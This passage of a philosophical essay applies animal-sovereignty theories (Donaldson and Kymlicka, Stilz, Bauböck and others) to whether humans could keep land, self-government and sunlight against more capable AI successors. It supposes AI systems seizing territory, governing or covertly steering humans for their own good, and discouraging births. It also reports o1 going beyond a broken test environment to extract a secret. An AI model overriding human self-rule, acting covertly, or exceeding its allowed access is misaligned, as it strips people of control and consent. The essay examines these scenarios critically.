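Papadopoulos also retells an Anishinaabe story that shows how animals without a government could still negotiate. The deer left their territory because people were wasting deer meat. Hungry people went to find them, listened to their complaint and promised to do better, and the deer came back. Papadopoulos treats leaving as a political act that set a limit on what humans could do. It worked because the people needed the deer, but AI successors might not notice if humans left.

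### Living there and governing there

Theories made for humans set more conditions for holding a right, but also grant more to those who meet them. In *Territorial Sovereignty* (2019), Anna Stilz, whose puzzle about Denmark and Norway came up earlier, bases a state's claim on occupancy, basic justice and self-determination.

The right of occupancy belongs first to individuals. A fisherman's work, friendships, church and retirement plans may all depend on living in one harbour. On Stilz's account, he has a right to live there if he lives there now or used to, if living there is fundamental to his relationships and pursuits, and if he came to live there without wrongdoing, such as driving out the people before him. A state then has a right to govern the area if it protects its people's basic rights and they can see themselves as authors of its institutions.

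A swift fox lives in one place and depends on it, but it has no institutions and no plans of the kind Stilz describes. Humans meet the conditions where their governments are decent. AI successors might have plans and excellent institutions and still have a weak claim based on occupancy. An AI that can copy itself to Iceland overnight loses little by leaving the valley, while the fisherman would lose most of what makes up his life. His claim rests on the fact that he can't move without that loss. An AI built into one city's power grid, with long friendships among its residents, would have a stronger claim than the AI that can copy itself elsewhere. AI successors that had emptied the valley by force could not claim to occupy it rightfully, at least at first.

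Greater ability doesn't defeat this right either. On Stilz's account, a state that meets a certain standard keeps its territory even if a neighbour would govern better. Denmark keeps Jutland even if Norway could run the hospitals there more efficiently. Her account fills a gap in the animal model, which gave no good reason for returning power to a modern city that depends on AI. The people of Windsor can't run the water plant, but they still live there, their lives are bound up with the place, and they have an interest in making their own laws.

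Margaret Moore, in *A Political Theory of Territory* (2015), gives the right to peoples. Members of a people identify with each other as a group, are able to maintain political institutions together, and have a history of doing so. They also have a shared attachment to the place where they live. Danes would qualify and so would many Indigenous nations, but humanity as a whole would not, as it has never governed itself as one body. Most wild animals would fail on institutions, though Donaldson and Kymlicka would probably say that a baboon troop has something close enough. (Her sustainability condition matters more for when a people might lose its right.)

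AI successors could probably build institutions quickly, and after a single year a group of very fast digital minds might claim more political history than Denmark has. The natural reply is that a long history with the valley matters because people became attached to the place through it, and a thousand years of debate inside a computer need not attach anyone to it.

The Oxford political theorist David Miller argues that nations gain a claim to land by adding value to it. The Dutch, for example, drained much of the Netherlands and built dykes to keep the sea out. Over generations, a nation also gives places meaning by burying its dead in them, fighting battles over them and putting them in songs. The nation can't take this value elsewhere, so it needs control of the territory to keep it.

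Only nations, meaning communities with a shared public culture that lasts for generations, can hold this right. Beavers transform a valley but probably don't have such a culture. Human nations meet the condition easily, and AI successors might eventually meet it.

Miller's theory is safer for humans than the better-use argument, because land does not go to whoever would add the most value. But it may be the least safe of the theories made for humans. If a nation gains its claim by transforming land over time, newcomers who took the land wrongly could gradually gain one too. For human conquerors this takes generations. AI successors could drain, rebuild and rename a province in a year, and they might feel strongly about what they had built. A defender of Miller could reply that a claim must take generations to form, and that the AI successors had no right to start transforming the land.

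### Writing the law together

Stilz's idea that people should be authors of their laws also applies between states. In *Can Human and Non-human Animals be Political Equals?*, a response to Donaldson and Kymlicka's recent work on animal politics, Bauböck points out that sovereign equality means more than being left alone. States also make international law as equals, by agreeing to treaties and through their practice over time. Luxembourg has much less power than China, but neither has a right to write the rules for the other.

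Bauböck accepts that humans should not interfere with wild animal communities. He also accepts that these communities need not guarantee their members anything like human rights before humans respect them, since demanding this would be "anthropocentric hubris". But he doesn't think animal communities can be authors of international law. The interspecies treaties that Donaldson and Kymlicka imagine would still be treaties among human states, monitored by human institutions. He expects relations between humans and animal communities to remain very unequal, and he thinks it is important to say so. If equality between states came to mean only protection, the world would lose something it needs to cooperate on problems such as climate change and the risks of AI.

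His argument gives humans a reason to reject the comparison with wolves, because humans can read a treaty, object to a clause and propose another. If AI successors wanted to settle who may use the valley, humans would have a claim to negotiate as equals as well as to be left alone. They could also object to living in Windsor as protected denizens. Bauböck thinks denizenship is a promising model for raccoons, who want no part in human politics, but says democracies have come to regard it as a problem for humans when it offers no path to citizenship.

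This claim lasts only as long as humans can take part. AI successors might divide the river among themselves through agreements that they revise a thousand times a second, in terms no human could follow. Humans would then be in roughly the position the moose are in now, with AIs making treaties about them and AI institutions checking compliance. By Bauböck's reasoning, humans would still have a claim against interference, because he grants that to animals, but they would no longer have a claim to an equal say. The AIs that did have a say would decide where non-interference begins.

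Being worse at lawmaking than AIs would not make humans unable to take part in it. Bauböck says that nobody is born with the abilities that political office requires, and that a society can teach every citizen a minimum level of them. Human legislators already vote on laws whose technical annexes few of them understand. Humans could perhaps agree on principles, such as how much water a town must have, and leave the details to AIs they trusted. If a slower procedure would let humans take part and AI successors refused to use it, the AIs would be excluding people who were able to participate.

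Donaldson and Kymlicka could say something similar for animals, and they do call for more direct and physical forms of democracy that animals could join. Bauböck does not want all politics to work this way. He thinks large societies need formal, complicated institutions, partly to stop authoritarian leaders from abusing power. AI successors might defend their own institutions in the same way, by saying that only very fast and complicated agreements prevent wars between AIs. If that were true, humans who had relied on Bauböck's argument against animals would find it awkward to answer the AIs.

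### Comparing the grounds

The table lists Donaldson and Kymlicka's sovereignty argument alongside the alternatives.

| Ground | Basis of the claim | Would greater capability defeat it? | Land covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sovereignty (Donaldson and Kymlicka) | A way of life that depends on a place and faces threats such as conquest | No | The whole habitat or homeland |
| Labour property (Milburn) | Being the first to work something unowned | No for land already worked; yes in practice for the rest, which faster workers could claim | Nests, dams, fields and towns |
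| Need-based property (Hadley) | Basic needs met from a territory | Possibly, if the stronger party can meet the needs in another way | The territory used, shared with other owners |
| Habitat (Cooke) | Needing a territory in order to survive or live well | Possibly, if an equally good life is available elsewhere | The territory needed |
| Grounded Authority (Papadopoulos) | Knowing the land and leaving enough for others | No | Shared land, with no general right to exclude |
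| Occupancy, justice and self-determination (Stilz) | Lives built in a place, under institutions that protect rights and belong to the people | No, if the standard stays fixed | Where people live and what their state justly governs |
| Peoplehood (Moore) | A group with shared institutions, history and attachment to a place | No, if the standard stays fixed | The people's homeland |
| National value (Miller) | Value that a nation has added to land over generations | Not at once, but newcomers might build up a rival claim | Land the nation has shaped or given meaning |
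| Shared lawmaking (Bauböck) | Taking part as an equal in making the law | Yes, if humans can no longer take part | None directly; it gives a say over all borders |

The grounds that require the most of claimants, such as institutions or lawmaking, put humans clearly above animals. A nation that relies on Moore or Bauböck can claim its territory against AI successors, and nothing in that argument requires it to stop clearing the gibbon's forest. But these grounds make the claim depend on a kind of ability, and AI successors could raise the required level, as they could with a threshold for dignity.

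Grounds for claiming land that are easy to meet, such as dependence on a place, protect humans however far AI successors surpass them. Humans will always need somewhere to live, and no improvement in AI can change a town's dependence on its river. But foxes in Saskatchewan and hogfish in Belize depend on places too, so humans who rely on these grounds have to respect the animals' claims.

Milburn suggests that sovereignty, property and habitat rights could complement each other for animals, and the same could be true for people. People could claim an equal part in lawmaking while they are able to take part, and rely on need or occupancy if they lose that ability. This seems the most sensible position for humans to take, though it still has the drawback that the claim humans would fall back on is one that animals share.

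Humans could give up less by granting animals a weaker right. Hadley's version would restrict people little, since a developer could usually build after talking to the animals' guardian, and Papadopoulos would welcome more of the tunnels that some communities already build so that turtles can cross under roads. But humans would also be choosing the strength of their own protection against more capable AI. A right that entitles turtles only to a tunnel under the motorway may entitle the people of the valley only to a footpath around the data centre.

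## Whether a stronger party may intervene for the weaker party's good

A stronger party may want to help the weaker party rather than take its land. Suppose a more capable AI wanted only to help humans, and could end most human disease and violence provided that it governed. It would make the laws, run the police and the hospitals, and decide who may travel during an outbreak. Would humans have any right to refuse? Philosophers have argued for more than a decade about a version of this question in which humans are the helpers and wild animals need the help.

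### The case for rescuing wild animals

Most wild animals are more like frogs, whose young nearly all die soon after birth, than like the elephants and wolves people tend to think of when they imagine wild animals looking after themselves. That is why Horta (2013), in *Zoopolis, Intervention, and the State of Nature*, describes wild animals as being in "a permanent state of humanitarian catastrophe" and living in what amount to failed states, which are roughly countries whose governments can no longer keep order or protect their people. After a war or an earthquake, rescuers usually try to restore the country to how it was before, but Horta thinks most wild animals have no better past to restore, so helping them would mean creating something new.

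Mannino (2015) explains in *Humanitarian Intervention in Nature* that if a population stays the same size, only about one offspring per parent can survive to breed. A lioness might have 20 cubs in her life and a trout 20,000 young. A lion cub therefore has about one chance in ten of surviving that long, and a young trout about one in ten thousand.

Donaldson and Kymlicka would respect the sovereignty even of species like the trout, partly because human intervention often goes wrong. Mannino replies that this is not obviously the cautious choice, because leaving a population alone could also be a terrible mistake if nearly all its members die painfully soon after birth. He adds that people tend to overlook harms they merely allow. He wants a long period of research and small trials before any larger interventions, which might use fertility control so that fewer animals are born only to die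 soon afterward.

Animals that care for their young also suffer heavy losses. In *The Problem of Predation in Zoopolis*, Cormier and Rossi cite an estimate that chimpanzees at Gombe, in Tanzania, kill 15% to 35% of the local red colobus monkeys each year. They say people would call similar losses in a human society a permanent catastrophe, and they argue that a community that cannot protect its members from permanent catastrophes lacks the competence that sovereignty requires.

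They also doubt that sovereignty would serve the colobus even if the community were competent. On Donaldson and Kymlicka's account, sovereignty protects an animal's interest in running her own life, but a colobus would share her sovereign community with the chimpanzees that eat her. Monkeys can't secede, as a persecuted human minority might try to do, but in principle humans could do something similar for them by moving predators and prey into separate sanctuaries, feeding the predators artificial meat, and managing everything almost invisibly.

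Cormier and Rossi don't recommend intervening to help wild animals now, because humans have little idea how to do it without causing something worse. But they think this ignorance is the main reason to leave the animals alone, so humans who learned enough might have a duty to intervene.

### Why Donaldson and Kymlicka would hold back

Donaldson and Kymlicka judge an animal's competence by the way of life it has evolved to lead. Gazelles have always lived with predators and food shortages, so a herd that loses members to lions is still competent. But a new plague could overwhelm animals that have no way of coping with it, so humans may help. Humans may also repair damage they caused.

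*Zoopolis*, as Cormier and Rossi summarise it, permits outsiders to intervene on a large scale if a catastrophe has struck, the help preserves or restores the community's self-rule, and the community does not reject it. Small acts of kindness are also acceptable. According to Mannino, Kymlicka has said that a hiker who sees a predator about to attack may make a noise to warn the prey.

Donaldson and Kymlicka say that preventing all predation would turn nature into a zoo. Humans would have to keep falcons away from songbirds, then stop the songbirds from breeding too fast once nothing ate them. They accept that it can be right to override someone's wishes briefly, as when a passer-by stops a drunk man from walking off a cliff. But the man is free again the next morning, whereas the songbirds would be under human control permanently. Captive wild animals often go on resisting for years by escaping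 or attacking their keepers, so their resistance is more than initial fear.

Donaldson and Kymlicka also compare animal communities with human countries. Some countries in Latin America and Africa have murder rates nearly a hundred times those of some countries in East Asia, yet nobody would allow Japan to declare Honduras a failed state and govern it as a protectorate. One reason is that greedy states would use safety as a pretext. Another is that Hondurans have an interest in living in their own way and making their own mistakes, even if Japanese administrators would make fewer. Few people would want to live in a police state with a permanent curfew, even if it had very little crime.

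Cormier and Rossi think this comparison fails because wild animals die violently at far higher rates, and because Hondurans can reduce their murder rate themselves, whereas the colobus have no prospect of stopping the predation. They are right about the rates. Each year, murder killed fewer than one in a thousand Hondurans even at its worst, around 2011, while the chimpanzees kill at least 150 of every thousand colobus. So the comparison does not show that the violence of predation is tolerable.

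But the scale of the violence doesn't refute the point about living in one's own way. It doesn't refute the zoo objection either, at least for now, since nobody knows how to build a sanctuary where a falcon's life would be worth living. If someone learned how, Donaldson and Kymlicka would have to argue that animals lose something important when others run their lives, however well they do it.

### When a state has failed and when it is a failed state

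Milburn (2016), in *Nonhuman animals and sovereignty*, imagines a country called Husbandria, where marauders live by killing farmers. The numbers balance, so neither group dies out, and the farmers may even come to accept the raids as part of life. Milburn thinks outsiders should still intervene. He asks why an island where stoats kill rabbits should count as a successful state if Husbandria doesn't.

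Donaldson and Kymlicka answer that stoats have to kill to live. They call it hypocritical to disqualify orcas from sovereignty for killing other species while excusing humans, who kill billions of animals a year because they like the taste.

Milburn replies that a state can fail at something without being a failed state. All human states fail animals, and many fail women and gay people. But a failed state has lost control and is unlikely to regain it. Human governments have control but use it badly, and their citizens can learn to use it better. Animal communities never had this kind of control and cannot acquire it, so it is not hypocritical to call them failed states without calling Canada one.

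This answers the charge of hypocrisy fairly well without committing Milburn to policing the stoats. He thinks a stoat cannot violate a rabbit's rights because it cannot understand right and wrong. A human who shot a wolf to save a deer would violate the wolf's rights. Milburn also suggests that regular help, such as food or medicine, could be compatible with sovereignty if it were not a cover for taking land. So on his account, whether a community is a failed state doesn't settle what outsiders may do to it.

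International law doesn't treat failure as the end of a state either. Woolaver (2019), in *State Failure, Sovereign Equality and Non-Intervention*, examines both the legal presumption that a failed state continues to exist and the claims that outsiders may administer such states or have a wider right to use force against them. Somalia had no working national government for most of the 1990s, but it remained a UN member and its neighbours did not acquire its land. If AI successors found a human country in the same condition, the precedent might support helping it govern itself again, but not annexing it.

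### Protectorates and wards

A protectorate falls between full independence and foreign rule. When Tonga was a British protected state, from 1900 to 1970, Britain controlled its foreign relations, while Tonga kept its own monarch and parliament.

Hooley proposes protectorates for wild animals and thinks they would handle borders, political representation and international protection better than sovereignty does. *Simian Sovereignty* (Goodin, Pateman and Pateman 1997) had explored a related idea for the great apes, an autonomous territory under international protection. Apes are better candidates for self-rule than the mixed inhabitants of a reef because they live in societies that settle their own quarrels. Under either proposal, much of the protectors' work would be controlling other humans, such as loggers and poachers.

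Donaldson and Kymlicka's 2025 book criticises a different arrangement they call wardship, in which a guardian makes decisions for someone else. In an interview with Meijer, Donaldson explains the criticism through the political theorist Stacy Clifford Simplican's idea of a "capacity contract". Philosophers often imagine political authority as an agreement among people who can reason abstractly about how to live together. Simplican argues that those who can take part in such an agreement gain the right to govern both themselves and everyone who can't. Animals then become wards of self-appointed human guardians.

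A protectorate need not make the weaker party a ward. Rangers could, for example, keep poachers out of a forest and leave its gorillas to choose their own leaders and routes. The gorillas would become wards if the rangers started deciding which gorillas could live together. The difference can be slight in practice, since a ranger who controls the only safe route out of the forest has a good deal of control over where the gorillas live.

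In *Animals and the Right to Politics with Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka*, a podcast interview by Hirtenfelder (2026), Kymlicka distinguishes steering rights from safeguard rights. Members of a society have the right to steer it, while outsiders have safeguards against harm but don't get a vote merely because a decision affects them. Donaldson and Kymlicka's recent work on political scale uses the example of the Two Row Wampum, a 1613 treaty between Dutch settlers and the Haudenosaunee, an Indigenous confederacy of the Great Lakes region. Its shell belt represents a ship and a canoe travelling down the same river, with neither people trying to steer the other's vessel.

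Donaldson tells Meijer that she and Kymlicka no longer use the word "sovereignty" for this, because some readers thought they were defending the modern nation-state. But she still thinks communities need protection from alien rule, even if the rulers mean well.

### An AI that could govern humans well

By Horta's standard, humans now do much better than trout. But around 1800, roughly four in ten children worldwide died before the age of five, and a more capable visitor might reasonably have called that a catastrophe and taken over. The figure is now below one in twenty, and humans brought it down without a more capable species governing them. This is good evidence for Cormier and Rossi's claim that human societies can improve without a takeover, but the improvement took two centuries, and many children died in that time whom an intervention might have saved.

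Ageing is a harder case. Most people who survive other dangers die of diseases of old age, and humans may never cure them. To an AI that could, ageing might look much as predation looks to Cormier and Rossi, like a permanent catastrophe that its victims mistake for a fact of life. Donaldson and Kymlicka would answer that their theory of justice takes human mortality as given. But Cormier and Rossi say that being unable to end predation now does not make it a fixed feature of animals' lives, and the same could be true of ageing.

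Cormier and Rossi's main reason for leaving wild animals alone is that humans know too little to help them safely. That reason would protect humans poorly, because a much more capable AI would know more, and the reason would weaken as the AI improved. Donaldson and Kymlicka's reason doesn't weaken in this way, because a society has an interest in steering itself however competent the outsider is.

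Protecting that interest might also require humans to give up less than gazelles do. Nobody can save all the gazelles from lions without managing where both of them live, but humans can be treated for a disease without anyone managing where they live. Donaldson and Kymlicka's conditions would let an AI offer cures, staff a hospital that had asked for help, or warn a city about an epidemic. An AI could probably do most of what it can about disease without making the laws.

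Violence is harder to end without power over people. But an AI might do it from out of sight, much as Cormier and Rossi imagine humans managing a sanctuary. It could delay a bus so that a man never meets the neighbour he would have stabbed, and it could do this kind of thing thousands of times a day. The zoo objection would not apply, because there would be no cages. On Donaldson and Kymlicka's view, it would still be wrong because outsiders would be steering the society and its members would have no chance to refuse. Many people would accept that to save the neighbour's life. Donaldson and Kymlicka's objection would be easier to defend when applied to a permanent system than to one delayed bus, which is closer to the hiker's noise.

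Milburn's reason for leaving stoats alone would not apply to human murderers, who understand right and wrong. An AI could therefore have a stronger reason to stop a murder than humans have to stop a stoat from killing. But by his account, many murders would not make a country a failed state, because its citizens could still learn to govern better.

Donaldson and Kymlicka discuss a much larger case, the 200 million women who the United Nations estimates are missing, mainly in India and China, because of infanticide, neglect, sex-selective abortion and similar practices. This violence is deliberate and avoidable, which counts in favour of intervention. But it is so much a part of daily life that an invasion would do enormous damage without necessarily ending it, and nobody proposes one. A very capable AI might be able to end the violence with less damage, which would remove part of their argument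 against invasion.

For Milburn, a human failed state would look more like Somalia in the 1990s than like Honduras. Donaldson and Kymlicka would also allow intervention against genocide and other massive abuses, even where a government was firmly in control. In Rwanda in 1994, the government and its militias helped kill around 800,000 people in about a hundred days. On any of these views, an AI that could have stopped the killing should have been allowed to. Donaldson and Kymlicka's conditions would then have required it to help Rwandans rebuild their own government and leave. Similarly, if a nuclear war destroyed every government on Earth, an AI could distribute food and run hospitals while people rebuilt, but it could not treat the war as proof that humans should never govern again.

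A protectorate modelled on Hooley's proposal would give an AI a more permanent role. The AI would be responsible for stopping other AIs from harming humans or taking their land, while human governments would keep control of schools, courts and taxes. Humans might badly need this protection, since they might be unable to stop the other AIs themselves. Whether the protector would keep its promise is a separate problem. But if the AI began to run the courts to reduce crime, humans would have become its wards.

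Under wardship, even a well-meaning AI could threaten humans. Mannino suggests that reducing the number of wild animals may sometimes be good for them, because many of their lives are short and painful. An AI that reached the same conclusion about many human lives could discourage births in the poorest countries without killing anybody. It might be wrong about whether those lives were worth living, and the people living them would probably say so. If humans held steering rights, the AI would have to persuade them, and they could ignore its advice.

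### What it changes that humans can say no

Mannino doubts that wild animals' avoidance of humans shows what they want, because the animals cannot understand the alternatives. A gazelle that runs from a vet, for example, has not compared life with and without veterinary care.

Humans can accept or refuse help more precisely than wild animals can. When a wolf runs away, an observer cannot tell whether it objects to the medicine or to the person holding it. Humans can read the results of a trial, ask what happened to the people who dropped out, and accept a malaria vaccine while refusing an AI police force. They can also agree to an intervention for only five years.

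An AI could still reply that humans who had never lived under good AI government didn't know what they were refusing. This is partly true. Donaldson tells Meijer that humans, like the baboons whose troop became more peaceful, find it hard to think their way into new relationships without experiencing them. A town could perhaps try AI government for a few years and then vote on whether to keep it. But the trial would be fair only if the town could still govern itself afterwards, and people forget skills they stop using, such as how to run a water plant.

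The AI's reply would also allow a much more capable AI to set aside almost any human refusal, however carefully people had thought about it, because a less capable party nearly always understands the alternatives less well. There must be some level of understanding at which a refusal binds even those who understand more. Doctors already accept that a competent patient may refuse an operation, although the surgeon knows far more about it.

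Among humans, one person may refuse help on behalf of another. When Cyclone Nargis struck Myanmar in May 2008, it left about 138,000 people dead or missing, and the military government obstructed foreign aid workers for weeks. Donaldson and Kymlicka require that the community not reject the help, but the generals were not the community. An AI that could reach the survivors directly might have asked whether they wanted help, then delivered food to those who did without taking over the country.

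The same problem arises when a majority consents. If 51% of a country voted to let an AI govern permanently, the other 49% and all later generations would also lose the right to govern themselves. A majority can decide many things for everyone, but a vote that no later majority could reverse seems much harder to justify.

### When the weaker party fails its own standard

AI successors could use one part of Donaldson and Kymlicka's defence of animals to argue against human self-rule. In 2013 Donaldson and Kymlicka said that critics who call wild animals incompetent look only at violence and hunger, and ignore how much better animals live within their ecological means than humans do. They cite the philosopher John Rawls's principle that a society may not recklessly use up its own resources and then claim those of its neighbours. They say that most human societies do this to wild animals all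 the time, and that outsiders may, and even must, intervene to prevent it.

In their newer work, Donaldson and Kymlicka link this to Moore's sustainability condition, which many human societies fail. They also say that humans' destruction of animal self-government undermines the moral foundation of humans' own claims to self-government. An AI could turn this into an argument against Canada:

1. A community has a right to govern itself only if it uses its land sustainably.
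2. Canada does not use its land sustainably.
3. So Canada has no right to govern itself, and an AI that would use the land sustainably may govern instead.

The step from 2 to 3 is mistaken. Even if Canada lost its right to govern, the AI would not gain that right just because it could do better. An AI's low emissions would no more give it a right to govern Canada than Japan's low murder rate gives Japan a right to govern Honduras.

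That still leaves Canada without a right of its own. Milburn thinks sustainability matters in a different way from violence, because protecting people from violence is a state's primary responsibility. This would let Canada keep its standing, but it weakens Donaldson and Kymlicka's defence of animals, since they offered sustainability as evidence that animal communities work well.

A better answer is probably to change premise 1 so that a community that uses its land unsustainably loses the right to keep using it that way but keeps the right to govern itself. Canada allowed overfishing off Newfoundland until the cod collapsed, and closed the fishery in 1992. Other countries had good reason to complain, but it would have been absurd for Norway to take over Newfoundland's schools. The revised premise fits the distinction between steering and safeguard rights, because outsiders could insist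 on an end to the harm without running the country.

Letting a more capable AI enforce environmental limits on behalf of wild animals would still give it a lot of power. Canada's emissions come from its power stations, farms, cars and heating, so an AI that enforced limits to protect the swift fox could shape much of the country's economy. Donaldson and Kymlicka could hardly object to the aim, since they think governments should enforce these duties to animals by law. They could insist that Canadians choose how to meet the limits, for example by building wind farms or eating less beef. The AI would also have to obey limits of its own, and if its data centres were warming the rivers, Canadians could make the same complaint about it. But a country could remove this reason for AIs to intervene by staying within the limits, which doesn't require its people to become as clever as the AI.

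## How much land, sunlight and space the model would give humanity

Donaldson and Kymlicka never set exact boundaries, but their rules against expansion and spillover are definite enough to draw rough ones. They wrote the rules for humans and wild animals, so applying them to AI successors is again a reconstruction. Under these rules, humanity would have no claim to the whole Earth, and its claim to sunlight would be much stronger than its claim to the Moon.

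### Occupied land and the starting date

Donaldson and Kymlicka want humans to "learn to live smarter and better on the sites we already occupy". The word "already" implies a cutoff date, since otherwise a company could clear a forest and then claim that it already occupied the place. The land a community lives on at that date is its territory, and anything it later takes from others is encroachment.

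The model fixes wild animals' borders roughly as they stand at present, and AI successors could benefit from the same choice of date. If they covered half of Ontario with data centres before anyone agreed on a border, the rule would let them keep that half and only require them to use it more wisely.

Humans would therefore want a date before AI successors began taking land for themselves. This fits the purpose of sovereignty, because a right against displacement does little good if it starts after the displacement. But the same reasoning would set the date for wild animals thousands of years ago, when there were only a few million humans, and restoring the borders of that time would evict almost everyone alive. Donaldson and Kymlicka leave most people where they are and ask for restitution instead. AI successors could likewise keep Windsor and offer its former residents a larger reserve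 farther north.

The best reason for letting people stay on land their ancestors took is that eviction would wreck the lives of people who did nothing wrong. That reason is much weaker for an AI that can copy itself elsewhere, which helps the human claim to land an AI has taken.

If a border freeze were announced, say, ten years in advance, both sides could rush to build, and AI successors would probably build faster. Governments dealt with a similar problem in Antarctica, where seven countries had claimed territory. Under the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, nothing a country does there while the treaty is in force can strengthen its claim, so nobody gains territory by hurrying to build a base. Humans and AIs could similarly agree that nothing built after talks began would count toward either side's claim.

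Past wrongs are harder to deal with. In 1964 most of Africa's newly independent states agreed to keep the borders they had at independence, although Europeans had drawn many of them through existing communities. The governments wanted to avoid wars, and they could accept the borders without thinking them fair. Fixing human and AI territory as of a certain date might keep the peace in the same way, without excusing what happened earlier.

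But this assumes that the wrong is over. *Colonial Animality*, an essay on Canadian colonialism and animals, criticises theories such as Donaldson and Kymlicka's for neglecting the colonial nature of the state. It follows the historian Patrick Wolfe, who described settler colonialism as a "structure not an event". On this view, Canada is still colonising Indigenous peoples through its laws and institutions, so a border that recognised all of Canada's present territory would recognise a wrong still in progress.

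This is a good reason to settle the border with AI successors separately from disputes among humans. AI successors would have to stay out of Ontario, and the Anishinaabe, whose homelands include much of it, could still press their claims against Canada. AI successors also couldn't justify moving in by pointing out that Canada took Indigenous land, because an earlier theft doesn't excuse a later one.

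However, it would matter who signs the agreement. In *Johnson v. M'Intosh*, the U.S. Supreme Court relied on a rule that European governments had adopted among themselves, under which the first to discover a territory had the sole right to acquire it from the inhabitants. The rule helped Europeans avoid fighting each other, but it also restricted Native Americans, who had never agreed to it. If Canada alone signed for everyone in Ontario, the Anishinaabe could similarly be restricted by an agreement they never accepted.

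### Wild land

The same rules would require humans to give up their claims to many remote wild areas, including much of the ocean. In their essay on political animals, Donaldson and Kymlicka say humans have annexed the high seas, the waters beyond any country's control, by defining them as a global commons for humans.

Humans therefore can't use the model to claim the whole Earth against AI successors. A nation could defend its towns and fields, but claiming every forest and seabed, whether or not anyone lived there, would treat those places as *terra nullius* (land belonging to no one), the attitude Kymlicka criticised in the GBS Schweiz interview.

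The remaining area would still be large. Farms and pasture cover roughly a third of the world's land, and towns and cities about 1%. Land makes up less than 30% of the Earth's surface, so the places humans most clearly occupy cover about a tenth of the planet.

Humans would share much of the land in between, such as forests that people log and coasts where they fish. Everyone living in a shared place would have a right to be there and use it, a right to be left alone, and a duty to help keep it in good condition. Donaldson and Kymlicka give the example of their own city, Kingston. It could still run its own affairs and frighten coyotes away from people, but it could not build a highway or block a waterway if this endangered the local beavers and coyotes.

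The human tenth might also shrink. Donaldson and Kymlicka would end animal farming, and by common estimates livestock and their feed take up about three-quarters of all farmland. Much of that land would be an obvious place to start restitution to wild animals. If cattle no longer grazed on a prairie, AI successors might argue, using Locke's idea of waste, that humans had abandoned it and anyone could take it, but the model would give it to the swift foxes.

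If humans gave up land where animals lived, it would not pass to AI successors. Neither an AI company nor a human company could open a mine in the caribou's part of the Arctic. Animal sovereignty might therefore keep AI successors off far more of the Earth than humans could claim for themselves, which gives humans a selfish reason to support it.

Animal territory would help protect human land only if AI successors accepted that animals have territory. They might suspect the animals' human representatives of bias, because a human trustee who refuses a mine on behalf of the caribou also keeps AIs away from human towns to the south. AI successors might offer to represent the caribou instead, and might understand them better than humans do. Humans and AIs would probably arouse the least suspicion by appointing trustees together and applying the same limits to every mine, whoever wanted it.

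Some places, such as the middle of the Antarctic ice sheet, have no sentient community whose sovereignty would keep AI successors out. The cold there would also help cool their computers. The rule against spillover would still apply. The ice sheet holds enough water to raise the world's seas by more than fifty metres, so waste heat that melted a small part of it could flood towns thousands of kilometres away.

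### Sunlight

Humans could keep every town and field and still lose everything if something blocked the Sun. Only a tiny part of the Sun's light reaches the Earth. From the Sun, the Earth looks like a small disc, and sunlight spreads out evenly in all directions, so Earth's share is the area of that disc divided by the area of a sphere as large as Earth's orbit:

1. The Earth's radius is about 6.4 × 10⁶ metres, so the disc has an area of π × (6.4 × 10⁶)², or about 1.3 × 10¹⁴ square metres.
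2. The Earth is about 1.5 × 10¹¹ metres from the Sun, so the sphere has an area of 4π × (1.5 × 10¹¹)², or about 2.8 × 10²³ square metres.
3. Dividing the first area by the second gives about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, or 4.5 parts in ten billion.
4. The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, so the Earth intercepts about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts.

AI successors that wanted the rest could build a Dyson shell, a structure or swarm of solar collectors surrounding the Sun. If the collectors lay between the Sun and the Earth, the Earth would freeze. Collectors beyond the Earth's orbit would cast no shadow on it, but enough of them would heat the planet with their infrared radiation.

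Nobody would need to land on Earth to do any of this, but it would still breach the model's rule against spillover, which covers changes to the climate. Blocking a little under 2% of the sunlight would cool the Earth about as much as doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm it. A very small structure would do no harm, since the Sun's output already varies by about 0.1% over its eleven-year cycle.

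AI successors might object that spillover means sending something harmful across a border, while a Dyson shell only blocks sunlight from reaching Earth. They might also argue that humans have no right to that light because nobody on Earth owns the Sun.

The law on shared rivers suggests an answer. A country that dams a river may ruin crops downstream without sending anything harmful there. Under the United Nations convention on shared rivers, adopted in 1997, states must use the water equitably and take care not to cause other states significant harm. Sovereignty protects a way of life that depends on a place, and taking away a river or sunlight can destroy that way of life just as an invasion can.

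The river rule also lets upstream countries use some of the water, so AI successors could ask for a fair share of the sunlight. They could use more than 99.9999999% of the Sun's light without reducing the amount that reaches Earth.

One country could not waive this protection for the others. If Bangladesh asked AI successors for some shade to slow global warming and Canada refused, the successors could not dim the Sun for Bangladesh alone.

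### Would a superintelligence spare the sunlight?

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2024), who has argued for many years that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, disputes the idea that the Earth's share is so small that it would be easy to leave alone. He wrote his essay, first posted on Twitter, in response to people who want faster AI development and say that superintelligences will ignore the Earth because the solar system is so big.

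Yudkowsky compares Earth's share of the Sun's light to $77 of the $170 billion fortune of the French businessman Bernard Arnault. Arnault could afford to give a particular stranger $77, but that is no reason to expect that he will. He argues that superintelligences that cared nothing for humans would likewise gain slightly by taking Earth's sunlight too, and would have no reason to leave it.

Optimists argue that humans could buy the sunlight instead, because of comparative advantage, the economic principle that a country can gain from trading with one that is worse at producing everything. In Yudkowsky's example, one country needs 26 hours of labour to make 30 hot dogs and 30 buns, and its neighbour needs 50. If each makes more of what it is relatively good at and they trade, they need only 25 and 45 hours. But the example assumes that the neighbour will go on existing, and doesn't compare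 the gains from trade with the gains from taking the neighbour's land, as Europeans often took land from Native Americans.

Yudkowsky also has to explain why a superintelligence would want all that light. He argues that companies train AIs to solve harder and harder problems, and that this makes the AIs persistent. His example is a 2024 security test in which OpenAI's o1 model was supposed to break into a program, but a fault kept the program from starting. The model found a way to start a new copy and made it reveal the secret text. This shows persistence at a task the testers had set, which is very different from wanting all of a star's light. But Yudkowsky only needs one superintelligence among many to want as much energy as possible.

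Several readers argued that AIs might care a little about humans. One cited arguments for this by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, which Carl Shulman largely accepts. Another pointed out that Arnault has given about $100 million to charity, roughly 0.1% of his wealth, so it would have been right to predict that he would spare something for the less fortunate. Others replied that he gives to causes he has chosen, and that an AI might care about humans without caring enough. If it valued a person's survival at a dollar, it would not spend far more than that to move her to a space station while it took the Earth apart.

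Matthew Barnett objected that the essay never shows that AIs wouldn't trade with humans. Killing people for their resources would mean fighting them and breaking whatever laws the AIs lived under, and the AIs might lose more than they gained.

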